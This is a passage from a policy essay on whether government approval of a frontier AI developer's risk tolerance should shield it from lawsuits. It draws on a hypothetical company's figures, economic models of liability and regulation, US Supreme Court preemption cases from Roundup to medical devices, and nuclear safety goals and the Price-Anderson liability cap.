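The approved minimum halves the poorest company's risk, while the liability shield increases the richest company's risk. Neither changes the middle company's risk, but the shield saves that company $300 million a year in expected damages at the victims' expense.

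Negligence law would produce a similar pattern. If courts correctly treated 0.02% as reasonable care, a company that reached it would owe nothing after a disaster, so the upper threshold would fall from $75 billion to $72 billion.

Larkfield knows these figures, but the regulator probably doesn't. A regulator that did would approve 0.02%, and the shield would do no harm to safety. But if approval brings immunity, Larkfield gains $360 million a year by getting 0.5% approved instead of 0.02%, so it has a strong reason to propose 0.5% and to keep quiet about the cheap improvements that would reduce the risk further.

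It is hard to say which row a real developer belongs in. A company's assets may overstate what it would have to pay because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, judges sometimes find ways to limit liability they regard as "enormous" or "indeterminate". Money also compensates poorly for death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that such partial compensation can by itself justify using both regulation and liability, at least where potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk.

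### Guessing what a court will demand

Regulation can also help when every firm is solvent and every victim sues. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990) considers a firm that faces a negligence rule and does not know how much care a court will demand. Extra care benefits this firm by making accidents less likely and by making a court less likely to find the firm careless.

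A firm that is very unsure of the legal standard takes too little care, because a little more would barely improve its chances in court. If it is only slightly unsure, it takes too much, because a little more care makes it nearly certain to avoid very large damages. The paper's example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology. Frontier AI looks similar today. According to AI Frontiers, nobody agrees on what phrases such as "reasonable protections" in state bills would require.

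A regulatory minimum raises the level of care a firm expects a court to demand, because the firm knows the court will not demand less than the minimum and may well demand more. The firm therefore takes more care, which helps if it was taking too little and makes matters worse if it was already taking too much. The best minimum is below the ideal level of care, because the firm will exceed the minimum. If compliance were a complete defense, the firm would no longer be uncertain about what a court would demand, so it would stop at the minimum, which the regulator had deliberately set below the ideal level.

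Schmitz points out that the regulator in this model could simply require the ideal level of care, which leaves no need for liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs an additional premise, which they call mild.

### How an approved level becomes a ceiling

William Buzbee, an American law professor, argued in 2007 that regulatory floors and ceilings differ in whether others can correct a federal agency's mistake. If the agency sets a floor too low, states can demand more and juries can find a compliant company careless, but a ceiling prevents both. A ceiling also makes capture more valuable to the industry, because a company has to win over only one agency.

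If approval comes with immunity, Larkfield has no legal incentive to reduce its risk below the approved 0.5%, because nobody can make it pay damages for stopping there. The company might still go lower for other reasons.

Reputation is the most obvious of these, since a disaster would drive away customers, employees and investors. For Larkfield, cutting risk from 0.5% to 0.02% costs $360 million a year, so reputation alone would justify the cut only if a disaster would cost the company more than $75 billion in lost business. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so reputation is the weakest incentive for the same companies that lawsuits fail to deter.

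Insurers and lenders may also demand more than the minimum rules require. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear operators which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how a company manages risk as a whole, as well as whether it complies with the rules. A liability shield would remove much of this pressure, because insurers have little reason to worry about lawsuits that the law forbids. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues more generally that insurers can police harm to outsiders only as far as the law makes companies liable for it.

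A company might also leave a margin for error. Larkfield can't measure its risk exactly, so if it would lose its immunity by exceeding 0.5%, it might aim for 0.3%, much as nuclear plants keep workers' radiation doses below the legal limit. Or it might expect the government to tighten the limit and decide that building in better safeguards now would be cheaper than adding them later.

But reducing risk below 0.5% costs money, and a rival that stops there has $360 million a year more to spend on computing power. Liability doesn't solve this problem either. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that one lab's progress could push others to move faster and take less care, and that courts could not sensibly hold the first lab responsible for the resulting harm.

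Larkfield may also fear that better results would bring a stricter limit. If it reported a risk of 0.02%, the agency would learn that 0.02% is achievable and might require it from then on. Larkfield would lose the freedom to relax later, so it might avoid making the improvement, or avoid measuring it. A company that expects the limit to fall whatever it does, however, invests early. To stop companies from holding back, the agency could promise to leave the limit alone for some years, but AI changes so quickly that the limit might be badly out of date by the end.

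### Disasters nobody could pay for

Every developer is judgment-proof for the largest disasters, meaning that it could not pay the full damages. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation would not be feasible. He writes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets any worse.

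Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when AI causes a smaller accident of a kind linked to the uninsurable risk. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, his follow-up on the calculation, developers' expected payments should roughly equal the harm they expect to cause.

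Suppose Larkfield can pay only $30 billion, leaving $70 billion of the disaster's harm uncompensated, and that the flaw behind the disaster also causes small accidents, which are always ten times as likely as the disaster. If courts added $7 billion in punitive damages to each small accident, those damages would make up the missing $70 billion on average. Larkfield would then choose a risk of 0.02%, as it would if it could pay in full.

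The scheme depends on small accidents being more common than the disaster. If they weren't, each award would have to be at least $70 billion, more than Larkfield has. Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first. Setting the awards also requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which a regulator would struggle to produce too. Finally, the US Supreme Court has been hostile to punitive awards that are very large multiples of the victim's loss.

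A shield could stop this mechanism from working, depending on which accidents it covers. SB 3444 would have protected developers only in very large disasters, so courts could still have punished them for smaller accidents. If a shield covered every harm from an approved model, courts could not punish the developer for any accident the model caused.

Requiring insurance is another way to raise the amount at stake. Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk by him (Harvard College, 2026). Compulsory cover of $80 billion would raise the amount Larkfield has at stake above the $75 billion threshold, but only if its premium fell when it became safer. The premium wouldn't fall if the insurer couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones, because it would charge both the same.

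A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs proposes "shared residual liability", modeled on the state associations that collect money from surviving insurers to pay a failed insurer's policyholders. If frontier developers had to cover damages that one of them could not pay, they would have a reason to watch each other's safety practices.

Supporters of liability disagree about how much to rely on it. van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could use only one, and see lawsuits mainly as a supplement. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability should come first because it deals directly with the core problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Ramakrishnan (2026), one of van der Merwe's co-authors, has since called liability on its own inadequate and in some respects "perverse", because society relies so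 heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks. Larkfield's memo from the hospital case illustrates this problem, because the engineers' own estimates became the family's best evidence. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where developers can design the records on which their liability will later depend.

### Models written for AI

Few economic models combine AI regulation with liability. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study algorithms whose harm to outsiders is highly uncertain before release. They find that neither government approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself. If testing is cheap, combining it with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm.

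Their more recent version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), relies on a more powerful regulator that decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator decides whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. This policy achieves the best outcome in their model. It requires much more of a government than ratification does, because an agency that only approved Larkfield's 0.5% would not necessarily run a trial or have the power to withdraw the model.

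In other economic models, a rule's effect depends on which company it applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. It finds that a weak safety minimum imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such effect in a model with one AI provider and several competing customers, and attributes the earlier result to simpler assumptions about costs and competition. In Tsoy's model, minimum rules raise safety spending, though strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Without rules, market pressure may be too weak to make the provider spend enough on preventing even lesser failures, such as toxic replies and bad advice, because its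 customers keep part of the benefit of safer AI. The model excludes catastrophes, so it offers little evidence about a $100 billion disaster.

### When lawsuits deter too much

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) makes a formal case for liability shields. In its model, a company decides whether to build something, such as a nuclear plant, and whether to take a precaution. Some designs are safe without the precaution, while others need it. After an accident, a court can see whether the company took the precaution but may mistake a safe design for an unsafe one. A company with a safe design might therefore have to pay damages for skipping a precaution it didn't need, and it might decide not to build. Society loses if the plant would have been worth more to the public than to its owner and the government can't subsidize it.

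A regulator can reduce this loss by judging designs in advance and limiting the damages for those it finds safe. Approval should end liability completely if the regulator never passes an unsafe design, or if an unsafe plant would still be worth having without the precaution. Otherwise, courts should award reduced damages, low enough for the safe companies to go ahead but high enough to discourage some of the unsafe ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might be efficient for vaccines and other medicines, but not for airplanes.

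Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, also finds that full liability can be too much. He studies AI that could help attackers as well as legitimate users. The developer can open access in stages and keep attackers out at first. In his main case, full liability is best if this early period is long enough. But if delaying wider access is costly, a shorter period with partial liability can be better.

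Frontier developers could make good use of this argument. Even with no safety spending, Larkfield's model causes only $1 billion in expected harm a year, and the model might easily be worth more than that to the public. Under Schwartzstein and Shleifer's test, that counts in favor of a complete liability shield.

Their other assumptions fit much less well. They set aside the judgment-proof problem, and they justify the shield as a way to attract companies that would otherwise stay out, whereas frontier developers are already racing one another. Their regulator also judges for itself which designs are safe, while an agency ratifying Larkfield's proposal would depend on Larkfield's tests. Most importantly, their model's shield is meant for companies with no worthwhile precautions left to take, but at 0.5%, Larkfield could still spend $360 million a year to prevent $480 million of expected harm.

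## Federal approval of pesticides, medical devices and medicines as a bar to lawsuits

Federal agencies already approve some products much as an agency would approve Larkfield's risk tolerance under ratification. A company submits a proposal and its own test data, and the agency decides whether the product is safe enough to sell. If the product later injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the approval bars the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court has ruled that it does for some products and not for others, most recently in a June 2026 case about a weedkiller.

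### A label without a cancer warning

John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of blood cancer. He sued in Missouri in 2019, arguing that the label should have warned him about cancer, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Monsanto.

The main law in the case was the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), which forbids companies to sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. The company sends the agency the product's formula, test results, any known ill effects and proposed wording for the label. To register the pesticide, the EPA must conclude that it will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects" on people or the environment, and that the label carries every warning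 needed to protect health. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the benefits of using the pesticide, so the agency decides how much risk is acceptable, though it doesn't have to express this as a number.

The EPA first approved Roundup's label in 1974, without a cancer warning. In 1991 it concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer later judged that glyphosate probably does cause cancer, but the EPA repeated its own conclusion in 2017 and again in 2019. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the EPA. But a federal appeals court vacated the agency's 2020 decision on glyphosate, and the EPA has been working on a new review that it expected to finish by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Trial Test of Remaining Roundup Claims After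 Supreme Court Win* (2026).

FIFRA bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. A jury verdict for failure to warn only orders a company to pay money, but it rests on a legal duty to give the warning. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, treated that duty as a state requirement, which both sides accepted. He held that the EPA's approval of a particular label creates a federal requirement. The company must use that label until the agency approves or orders a change, and it may face civil or criminal penalties if it doesn't. Durnell's claim would have required a cancer warning that the approved label lacked, so federal law barred it.

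On the justices' reading of FIFRA, once the EPA had approved Roundup's label, Monsanto could treat it as a federal requirement that no jury could override, even though manufacturers write the first draft of their own labels. The justices did not decide whether Roundup had caused Durnell's cancer, because it made no difference under that reading.

### The clause that denies companies a defense

One provision of FIFRA seems to weigh against treating registration as a bar to lawsuits. Under 7 U.S.C. § 136a(f)(2), registration is never "a defense for the commission of any offense" under the act. It is only prima facie evidence, which suffices unless rebutted, that the pesticide and its label comply with the registration rules.

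Under FIFRA, a pesticide that lacks a necessary warning is misbranded, and selling it is an offense. Durnell argued that if the EPA's approval can't protect Monsanto from a federal misbranding charge, it shouldn't protect the company from a state lawsuit over the same missing warning.

Kavanaugh replied that the sentence covers only offenses under FIFRA, which do not include state tort claims. He also thought Monsanto was relying on more than registration alone, since the EPA had specifically examined whether glyphosate causes cancer and had not required a warning. He regarded the sentence as left over from the original 1947 act, under which the government could not refuse to register a pesticide, so registration did not show that a product complied with the law. He added that in practice the EPA does not prosecute companies for using the label it has told them to use, which the government's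 lawyer had confirmed at oral argument.

In a dissent that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson gave a counterexample involving Roundup itself. In 1999 the EPA approved a label without a leak warning for one Roundup product. The agency soon decided that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it penalized Monsanto for misbranding.

She argued mainly that an approved label can still break the law, because approval is only prima facie evidence of compliance. She concluded that a company's legal duty comes from the general rule that a label must carry all necessary warnings, not from the approved label itself. Missouri law imposes the same duty. In her view, FIFRA does not bar state claims that duplicate a federal duty, because they add nothing to it.

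The leak case counts against Kavanaugh's account of how the EPA behaves, but less so against his point about glyphosate. Nothing in Jackson's account suggests that the EPA had considered a leak warning in 1999 and rejected it, whereas it had examined glyphosate's link to cancer several times.

### What the justices made of *Bates*

Both sides claimed support from *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005), the only earlier case in which the Supreme Court had interpreted FIFRA's preemption clause. The plaintiffs alleged that Dow had not warned them that its pesticide would stunt crops in a certain type of soil. The Court held that states could enforce labeling duties equivalent to FIFRA's and sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the duty behind this claim was equivalent.

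Kavanaugh distinguished *Bates* as a case about whether a pesticide worked. The EPA had not reviewed that question, so its approval had settled nothing about crops, but the agency does review safety. He also borrowed an example from the *Bates* opinion, in which a jury could not hold a company liable for failing to print "DANGER" on a label if an EPA regulation required "CAUTION" instead. He saw the approval of a single label as equivalent to such a regulation.

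Jackson thought the comparison failed because a regulation sets a general rule, while registration is a decision about one product. She also pointed out that the Court would have had no reason to send *Bates* back to the lower court in 2005 if approving a label ruled out every other warning. That same year, the justices told a lower court to reconsider a ruling that barred a safety claim against Monsanto, which would have been pointless if *Bates* applied only to claims about effectiveness.

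This dispute matters for ratification because an agency that signed Larkfield's proposal would be deciding about one company, not writing a rule for the industry. Before *Durnell*, nearly every court that had considered the Roundup claims had allowed them, and Jackson could cite only one federal appeals court that had ruled the other way. A developer can now argue with much more confidence that a signed proposal overrides state juries, at least if Congress has written a preemption clause like FIFRA's.

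### New evidence after approval

Durnell also raised the problem of evidence that appears after an agency has approved a product. Kavanaugh answered by listing the EPA's powers. Manufacturers must report new information about harmful effects, and face penalties if they don't. The agency can demand more data, order a new warning, or suspend or cancel a registration, and it must formally review every registration every 15 years. Anyone can petition the agency to act and can go to court if it refuses.

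Jackson, quoting *Bates*, argued that lawsuits encourage a manufacturer, in a way those powers may not, to keep looking for injuries its product might be causing, because it will have to pay for the ones it misses. A duty to report what the company knows doesn't give it the same reason to find out more.

That concern seems more serious for AI than for weedkillers. The EPA had half a century to study glyphosate, which stayed the same chemical throughout. An agency for AI could have every power on Kavanaugh's list and still rely on evidence about a model that Larkfield had already replaced.

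### Why approval protects device makers more than drug companies

Kavanaugh called *Riegel v. Medtronic* "dispositive". In that case, decided eight to one, Scalia (2008) wrote for the Court that federal law bars lawsuits over the safety and effectiveness of a medical device that has received premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims that approval blocks when they go beyond the federal requirements. They include strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in a device's design, testing, manufacture, labeling or marketing.

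This protection is much broader than Monsanto's. FIFRA's preemption clause covers labeling and packaging, while the clause for medical devices covers any state requirement that relates to a device's safety or effectiveness, including requirements for its design.

But a device maker gets this protection only if the FDA has reviewed the device's safety. Some devices reach the market through a quicker process called 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA checks that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over the design and labeling of a device cleared this way. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) explains that the Court kept the distinction between clearance and premarket approval in *Riegel* because clearance focuses on equivalence and premarket approval on safety. If an agency only checked whether Larkfield's safety framework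 was as thorough as its competitors', its review would be closer to clearance.

A year after *Riegel*, however, the Court allowed a claim over a prescription drug's warnings in *Wyeth v. Levine*, even though the FDA had approved them. Congress had not written an express preemption clause for prescription drugs, so the manufacturer had to show that state law conflicted with federal law. It couldn't, because an FDA procedure lets the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. The federal government, supporting Monsanto, argued that pesticide companies have no such freedom, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grapples with Roundup*.

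Makers of generic drugs can't strengthen their warnings on their own, because they must use the same label as the brand-name version. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court therefore blocked failure-to-warn claims against generic manufacturers. A patient's right to sue over an inadequate warning could therefore depend on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic, even though both carried the same label.

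In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court largely rejected the argument that a company can always avoid a conflict between state and federal law by taking its product off the market. The family in the Larkfield case would probably also fail if they argued that Larkfield could have chosen not to release its model.

| Case | What the agency had done | What decided the case | State claim |
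| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Lohr* (1996) | FDA cleared a device as equivalent to an older one | The review was about equivalence, not safety | Allowed |
| *Bates* (2005) | EPA registered a pesticide without reviewing whether it worked | States may enforce duties equivalent to FIFRA's | Allowed if equivalent |
| *Riegel* (2008) | FDA approved a device after reviewing its safety | An express clause covered safety requirements | Barred |
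| *Wyeth* (2009) | FDA approved a brand-name drug's label | The company could strengthen the warning alone | Allowed |
| *PLIVA* (2011) | FDA rules tied a generic drug's label to the brand's | The company could not change the warning alone | Barred |
| *Durnell* (2026) | EPA approved a label without a cancer warning | An express clause covered labels, and the company had to use the approved one | Barred |

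### How a court would treat a ratified risk tolerance

Suppose Congress creates an agency to ratify risk tolerances, the agency approves Larkfield's 1%, and the family sues over the missing filter. The court would look first for an express preemption clause. Without one, Larkfield would have to show that state law conflicts with federal law, and would probably fail. A tolerance of 1% is a maximum, so Larkfield could have installed the filter and cut its risk to 0.3% without breaking any federal rule. In that respect it would resemble the drug company in *Wyeth*.

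An express clause could change the result even if Larkfield remained free to install the filter. Jackson found at least six occasions when the EPA let manufacturers, including a subsidiary of Monsanto's parent company, Bayer, add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval. Kavanaugh insisted that Monsanto needed permission, but he added in a footnote that this didn't matter. The EPA had not required a cancer warning, so a state rule demanding one would still be "in addition to" the federal requirements. By the same logic, a state duty to install the filter would be a requirement in addition to the 1% limit, and the clause would block it.

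According to Gibson Dunn, the justices alerted Congress in *Riegel* that they would normally read the word "requirements" to include the duties courts enforce in tort cases. A member of Congress might therefore vote for a clause that stops states from imposing extra "requirements" on AI developers, thinking only of state legislatures, and end up blocking the family's lawsuit as well.

The family's best remaining argument would be that the agency had never considered the filter. Monsanto won partly because the EPA had specifically examined whether glyphosate needed a cancer warning. Larkfield would answer that the agency had decided how much risk was acceptable overall and left the choice of safeguards to the company. It is hard to predict which argument would win, because the products in these earlier cases had specific labels and designs for an agency to approve, while a risk tolerance sets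 only a total amount of risk.

Larkfield would have the strongest protection from lawsuits if the agency approved its full set of safeguards and barred it from changing any of them without permission, much as the FDA does with medical devices. But Larkfield would then need the agency's permission to add the filter, and its safeguards would be harder to improve.

### The Roundup claims that survived

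*Durnell* did not end the Roundup litigation, although Bayer's shares rose 17% on the day of the ruling. Jennifer Moore, a lawyer who helped win a $25 million verdict over Roundup, said that people could still sue for defective design, general negligence and violations of consumer protection law, according to the Daily Journal's *Bayer Roundup win expected to doom thousands of claims* (2026). Kavanaugh noted that states may still regulate or even ban the sale of a pesticide. It is a little strange that Missouri could forbid stores to sell Roundup but could not require a cancer warning on the bottle.

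Soon afterward, three women with non-Hodgkin lymphoma claimed in a St. Louis court that Roundup was defectively designed and that Monsanto had not tested it properly. Bayer argued that *Durnell* ruled out the design claims too, but the case went to trial at the end of September. The women's lawyer told the jury that the EPA's safety review was outdated and based on incomplete science. Bayer's lawyer pointed to decades of reviews by the EPA and other regulators. Federal approval served only as evidence here, as it does under the ordinary rule on compliance.

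The jury sided unanimously with Bayer on 29 October. Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026) quotes analysts who called the verdict a positive first sign for the company on the routes still open to plaintiffs. But it is only one trial, and Bayer had already counted favorable outcomes in 17 of the previous 25.

Bayer will still pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades to resolve thousands of claims, under a settlement that a Missouri court approved in November (Associated Press, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weedkiller*, 2026). A judge had given the deal preliminary approval in March, before the justices ruled. By then Bayer had spent years defending itself against claims that federal law never allowed, as the Court now reads it.

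Congress could also undo the ruling by amending FIFRA. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had already sponsored an amendment that removed language on national uniformity in pesticide labeling from the farm bill. After the ruling, she promised a bill to strip pesticide companies of any liability protection, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026).

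### Did protection make the products more dangerous?

*Durnell* is too recent to have had a measurable effect on anyone's health, and Roundup's earlier history doesn't settle whether lawsuits made people safer. Monsanto phased out the glyphosate in its Roundup products for home use, although the EPA had not required even a warning. Kavanaugh mentioned this without giving a reason, but fear of lawsuits is a plausible one, given that the litigation has cost Bayer more than $11 billion. If glyphosate causes cancer, lawsuits may well have protected home gardeners from a danger the EPA had missed. If the EPA is right that it doesn't, the lawsuits cost Bayer billions and may have deprived gardeners of a useful product without making anyone safer.

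*Riegel* offers a better chance to measure the effect, because it protected the makers of devices with premarket approval but not the makers of 510(k) devices. A researcher could compare recalls and injuries in the two groups before and after 2008. If injuries rose only among patients with the newly protected devices, that would be fairly good evidence that the threat of lawsuits had been keeping those devices safer.

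The comparison would have to account for the different risks that the two groups of devices carry to begin with. Injury reports are also an unreliable measure, because a company that no longer fears lawsuits might report problems more openly or might stop looking for them. And a count of injuries would leave out patients who benefited from a device that its maker would not have developed without protection from lawsuits, which is the benefit that Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model would predict. The justices in both cases were interpreting what Congress had written and did not rely on such a comparison, so their rulings are good evidence of how approval affects lawsuits but very weak evidence about safety.

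Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority in full, but suggested in a separate opinion that regulatory schemes like FIFRA often favor large established companies. These companies can influence an agency's rules and can afford the studies required for registration, which smaller rivals may not be able to afford. He offered no data on the pesticide industry, but his argument applies readily to AI. A developer with hundreds of safety researchers could produce the evidence for a ratified tolerance at a much lower cost, relative to its size, than a new competitor could, so it might welcome a demanding process.

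### Wording for each outcome

Congress could avoid much of this litigation by specifying the legal effect of approval when it creates the approval process. An AI statute would need roughly the following provisions for each effect, from none to preemption.

| Intended effect | What the statute would provide |
| --- | --- |
| No effect | Courts may not consider the approval in a civil case |
| Evidence of care | Approval does not limit any claim for damages under state law, but a jury may consider it |
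| Rebuttable presumption | Courts presume that a developer within its approved level took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proves otherwise |
| Affirmative defense | The developer is not liable if it proves that the agency considered the risk and the precaution at issue, with accurate and current information |
| Immunity | Nobody may recover damages for a covered harm if the developer met the conditions of its approval |
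| Preemption | No state may impose requirements in addition to or different from the approved ones, including through tort judgments |

If Congress wanted to preserve lawsuits, it would have to carefully word any clause that rules out approval as a defense. FIFRA rules out registration as a defense only to offenses "under this subchapter", which did not help Durnell, who sued Monsanto under Missouri law and lost. An AI statute would need to mention state tort claims by name. Illinois's SB 315 comes close by preserving rights and remedies under existing law.

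The scope of a preemption clause matters as much as its strength. If the clause covered only what developers must publish in their safety frameworks, the family could still argue that Larkfield's model was badly designed, as the three women in St. Louis did about Roundup. A clause covering the safety of the model itself would probably end the case, as the medical device clause did in *Riegel*. The same distinction matters for the preemption clause in the federal FRONTIER Act.

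A state law on the effect of approval would be easier for a state to undo than a federal one. If a state made approval a complete defense and later regretted it, its legislature could repeal the defense, whereas a state that objected to federal preemption would have to persuade Congress.

Thomas's opinion also questioned whether an agency's decision counts as one of the federal "Laws" that the Constitution makes supreme over state law, since Congress and the president make laws together. No other justice joined him, but if his view prevailed, a developer could not rely on an agency's approval to block a state lawsuit, and Congress might have to write the risk limit into the statute itself.

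Congress would also have to decide when an approval stops protecting a developer from lawsuits. FIFRA leaves a label in force until the EPA acts, so any delay benefits the manufacturer. An AI statute could instead end the protection automatically when the developer releases a materially different model, withholds a test result, or learns of a danger that the agency never considered. Larkfield would then have to return to the agency to regain protection, and the family could sue over anything that happened in the meantime.

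## Nuclear power: public risk limits and capped liability

Nuclear regulation comes closer to government approval of a risk level than the pesticide and device cases, in which agencies approved labels and designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has specified numerically how much risk a reactor should add to the lives of people nearby. Congress has also capped what the industry must pay after an accident, and courts have had to decide whether a plant's operator can be negligent even if the plant stayed within federal limits.

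### One-tenth of one percent

Federal law requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public but doesn't define the phrase. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to explain more clearly how safe a reactor had to be.

Many people helped shape the NRC's safety goals, according to its official history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The NRC's expert advisory committee proposed a trial set of numerical goals in 1980. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed its own, and two workshops in 1981 included universities and public interest groups. The commission published a draft in 1982, began testing a revised version in 1983, and adopted the final goals in August 1986.

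Under the first numerical goal, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person living within a mile of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths among people within 10 miles. About 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year at the time, so the first goal limits the risk to roughly 1 in 2 million a year. Cancer killed about 1 in 500, so the second limits it to about 1 in 500,000.

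Many industry commenters wanted a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. The trade group had proposed limiting the yearly risk of death to 1 in 100,000. That is 20 times looser than the first goal, although it applied to the most exposed neighbor rather than the average one. The industry clearly influenced the process, but it did not get the looser limit it wanted.

Nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 2 million, so the NRC needed a target for the reactor itself. It settled on a chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, which both the trade group and the advisory committee had suggested. The building around the reactor should contain the radiation in at least 9 out of 10 of those accidents. Together, the two targets allow a serious release about once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. With roughly 95 reactors running in the country, the core damage target allows about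 one accident with severe core damage per century.

The 1986 policy also suggested limiting the chance of a "large release" of radiation to 1 in a million. The staff spent years trying to define "large" but gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent.

### Goals that no plant has to meet

A plant can miss the safety goals without breaking any rule, and meeting them gives it no protection in court. The commission decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing standards. Each plant had to comply with the regulations, and the commission wanted its staff to use the goals to judge whether those regulations as a whole were strict enough. The goals also leave out sabotage, because the commission saw no basis for measuring that risk. An agency trying to estimate the risk of criminals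 using Larkfield's model would have the same difficulty.

The safety goals affect what the NRC can demand of existing plants. If it wants an upgrade that goes beyond adequate protection, it must usually show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost, and its staff use the goals to screen out proposals that would improve safety too little. The 1982 draft of the goals called for weighing further improvements even at plants that met the numerical guidelines. Under the 1983 trial version, staff were to do no more cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all of that version's objectives. The final policy dropped that instruction.

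A sample of plants were safer than the health goals required. The commission said this might or might not mean its regulations were too conservative. The plants' operators had not let the risk rise to the level the goals allowed, probably because they had to follow detailed engineering rules that were stricter in practice.

### Who pays after an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. Private companies had told Congress they would have to leave the business without such a limit, according to Scirica's (1995) opinion in *In re TMI* for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model describes this situation, in which the threat of damages keeps a useful industry from starting.

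The act now provides two layers of compensation. The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If damages exceed that, every reactor operator in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments of at most about $25 million. Together the layers come to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that amount the industry owes nothing, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims. In 2024 Congress extended the act for 40 years.

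In return, victims can draw on a pool that can collect $16 billion, which one operator might not have. If the NRC declares an accident "extraordinary", operators also give up some of their usual defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The NRC declined to make that declaration for Three Mile Island.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima accident would cost more than 13 trillion yen, then well over $100 billion. Suppose an American accident caused $116 billion of damage, $100 billion more than the cap. If the probability of such an accident was 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, the cap would be worth $1 million a year to each reactor, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity that a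 large reactor sells. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $10 million. Disagreements about the size of the subsidy are therefore largely about the chance of a disaster. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

Whether the cap makes operators less careful may depend more on how the pool divides the bill than on the total. A company with one reactor owes the same $166 million whether the accident happened at its own plant or at one 2,000 miles away. That gives operators a reason to watch each other, much like the "shared residual liability" proposed for AI developers. But it also means such a company pays only about 1% of the pool's share even if its own carelessness caused the accident.

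A careless company can also lose its own reactor. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, and the damaged unit never ran again. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, argued in 1981 that utilities might need more safety to protect this investment than the public demanded. He accepted that regulators would still have to require remote sites and containment buildings, because these protect the neighbors but not the plant. An AI developer has less of this incentive, because its model still works after criminals use it to attack a hospital.

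All of this is hard to test because nobody has seen how American operators would behave without the cap, which has covered the country's commercial reactors almost from the beginning.

### Punitive damages for Karen Silkwood

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974, she and her apartment were found to be contaminated with plutonium, and she died in a car crash later that month. Her father sued the company over the contamination, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

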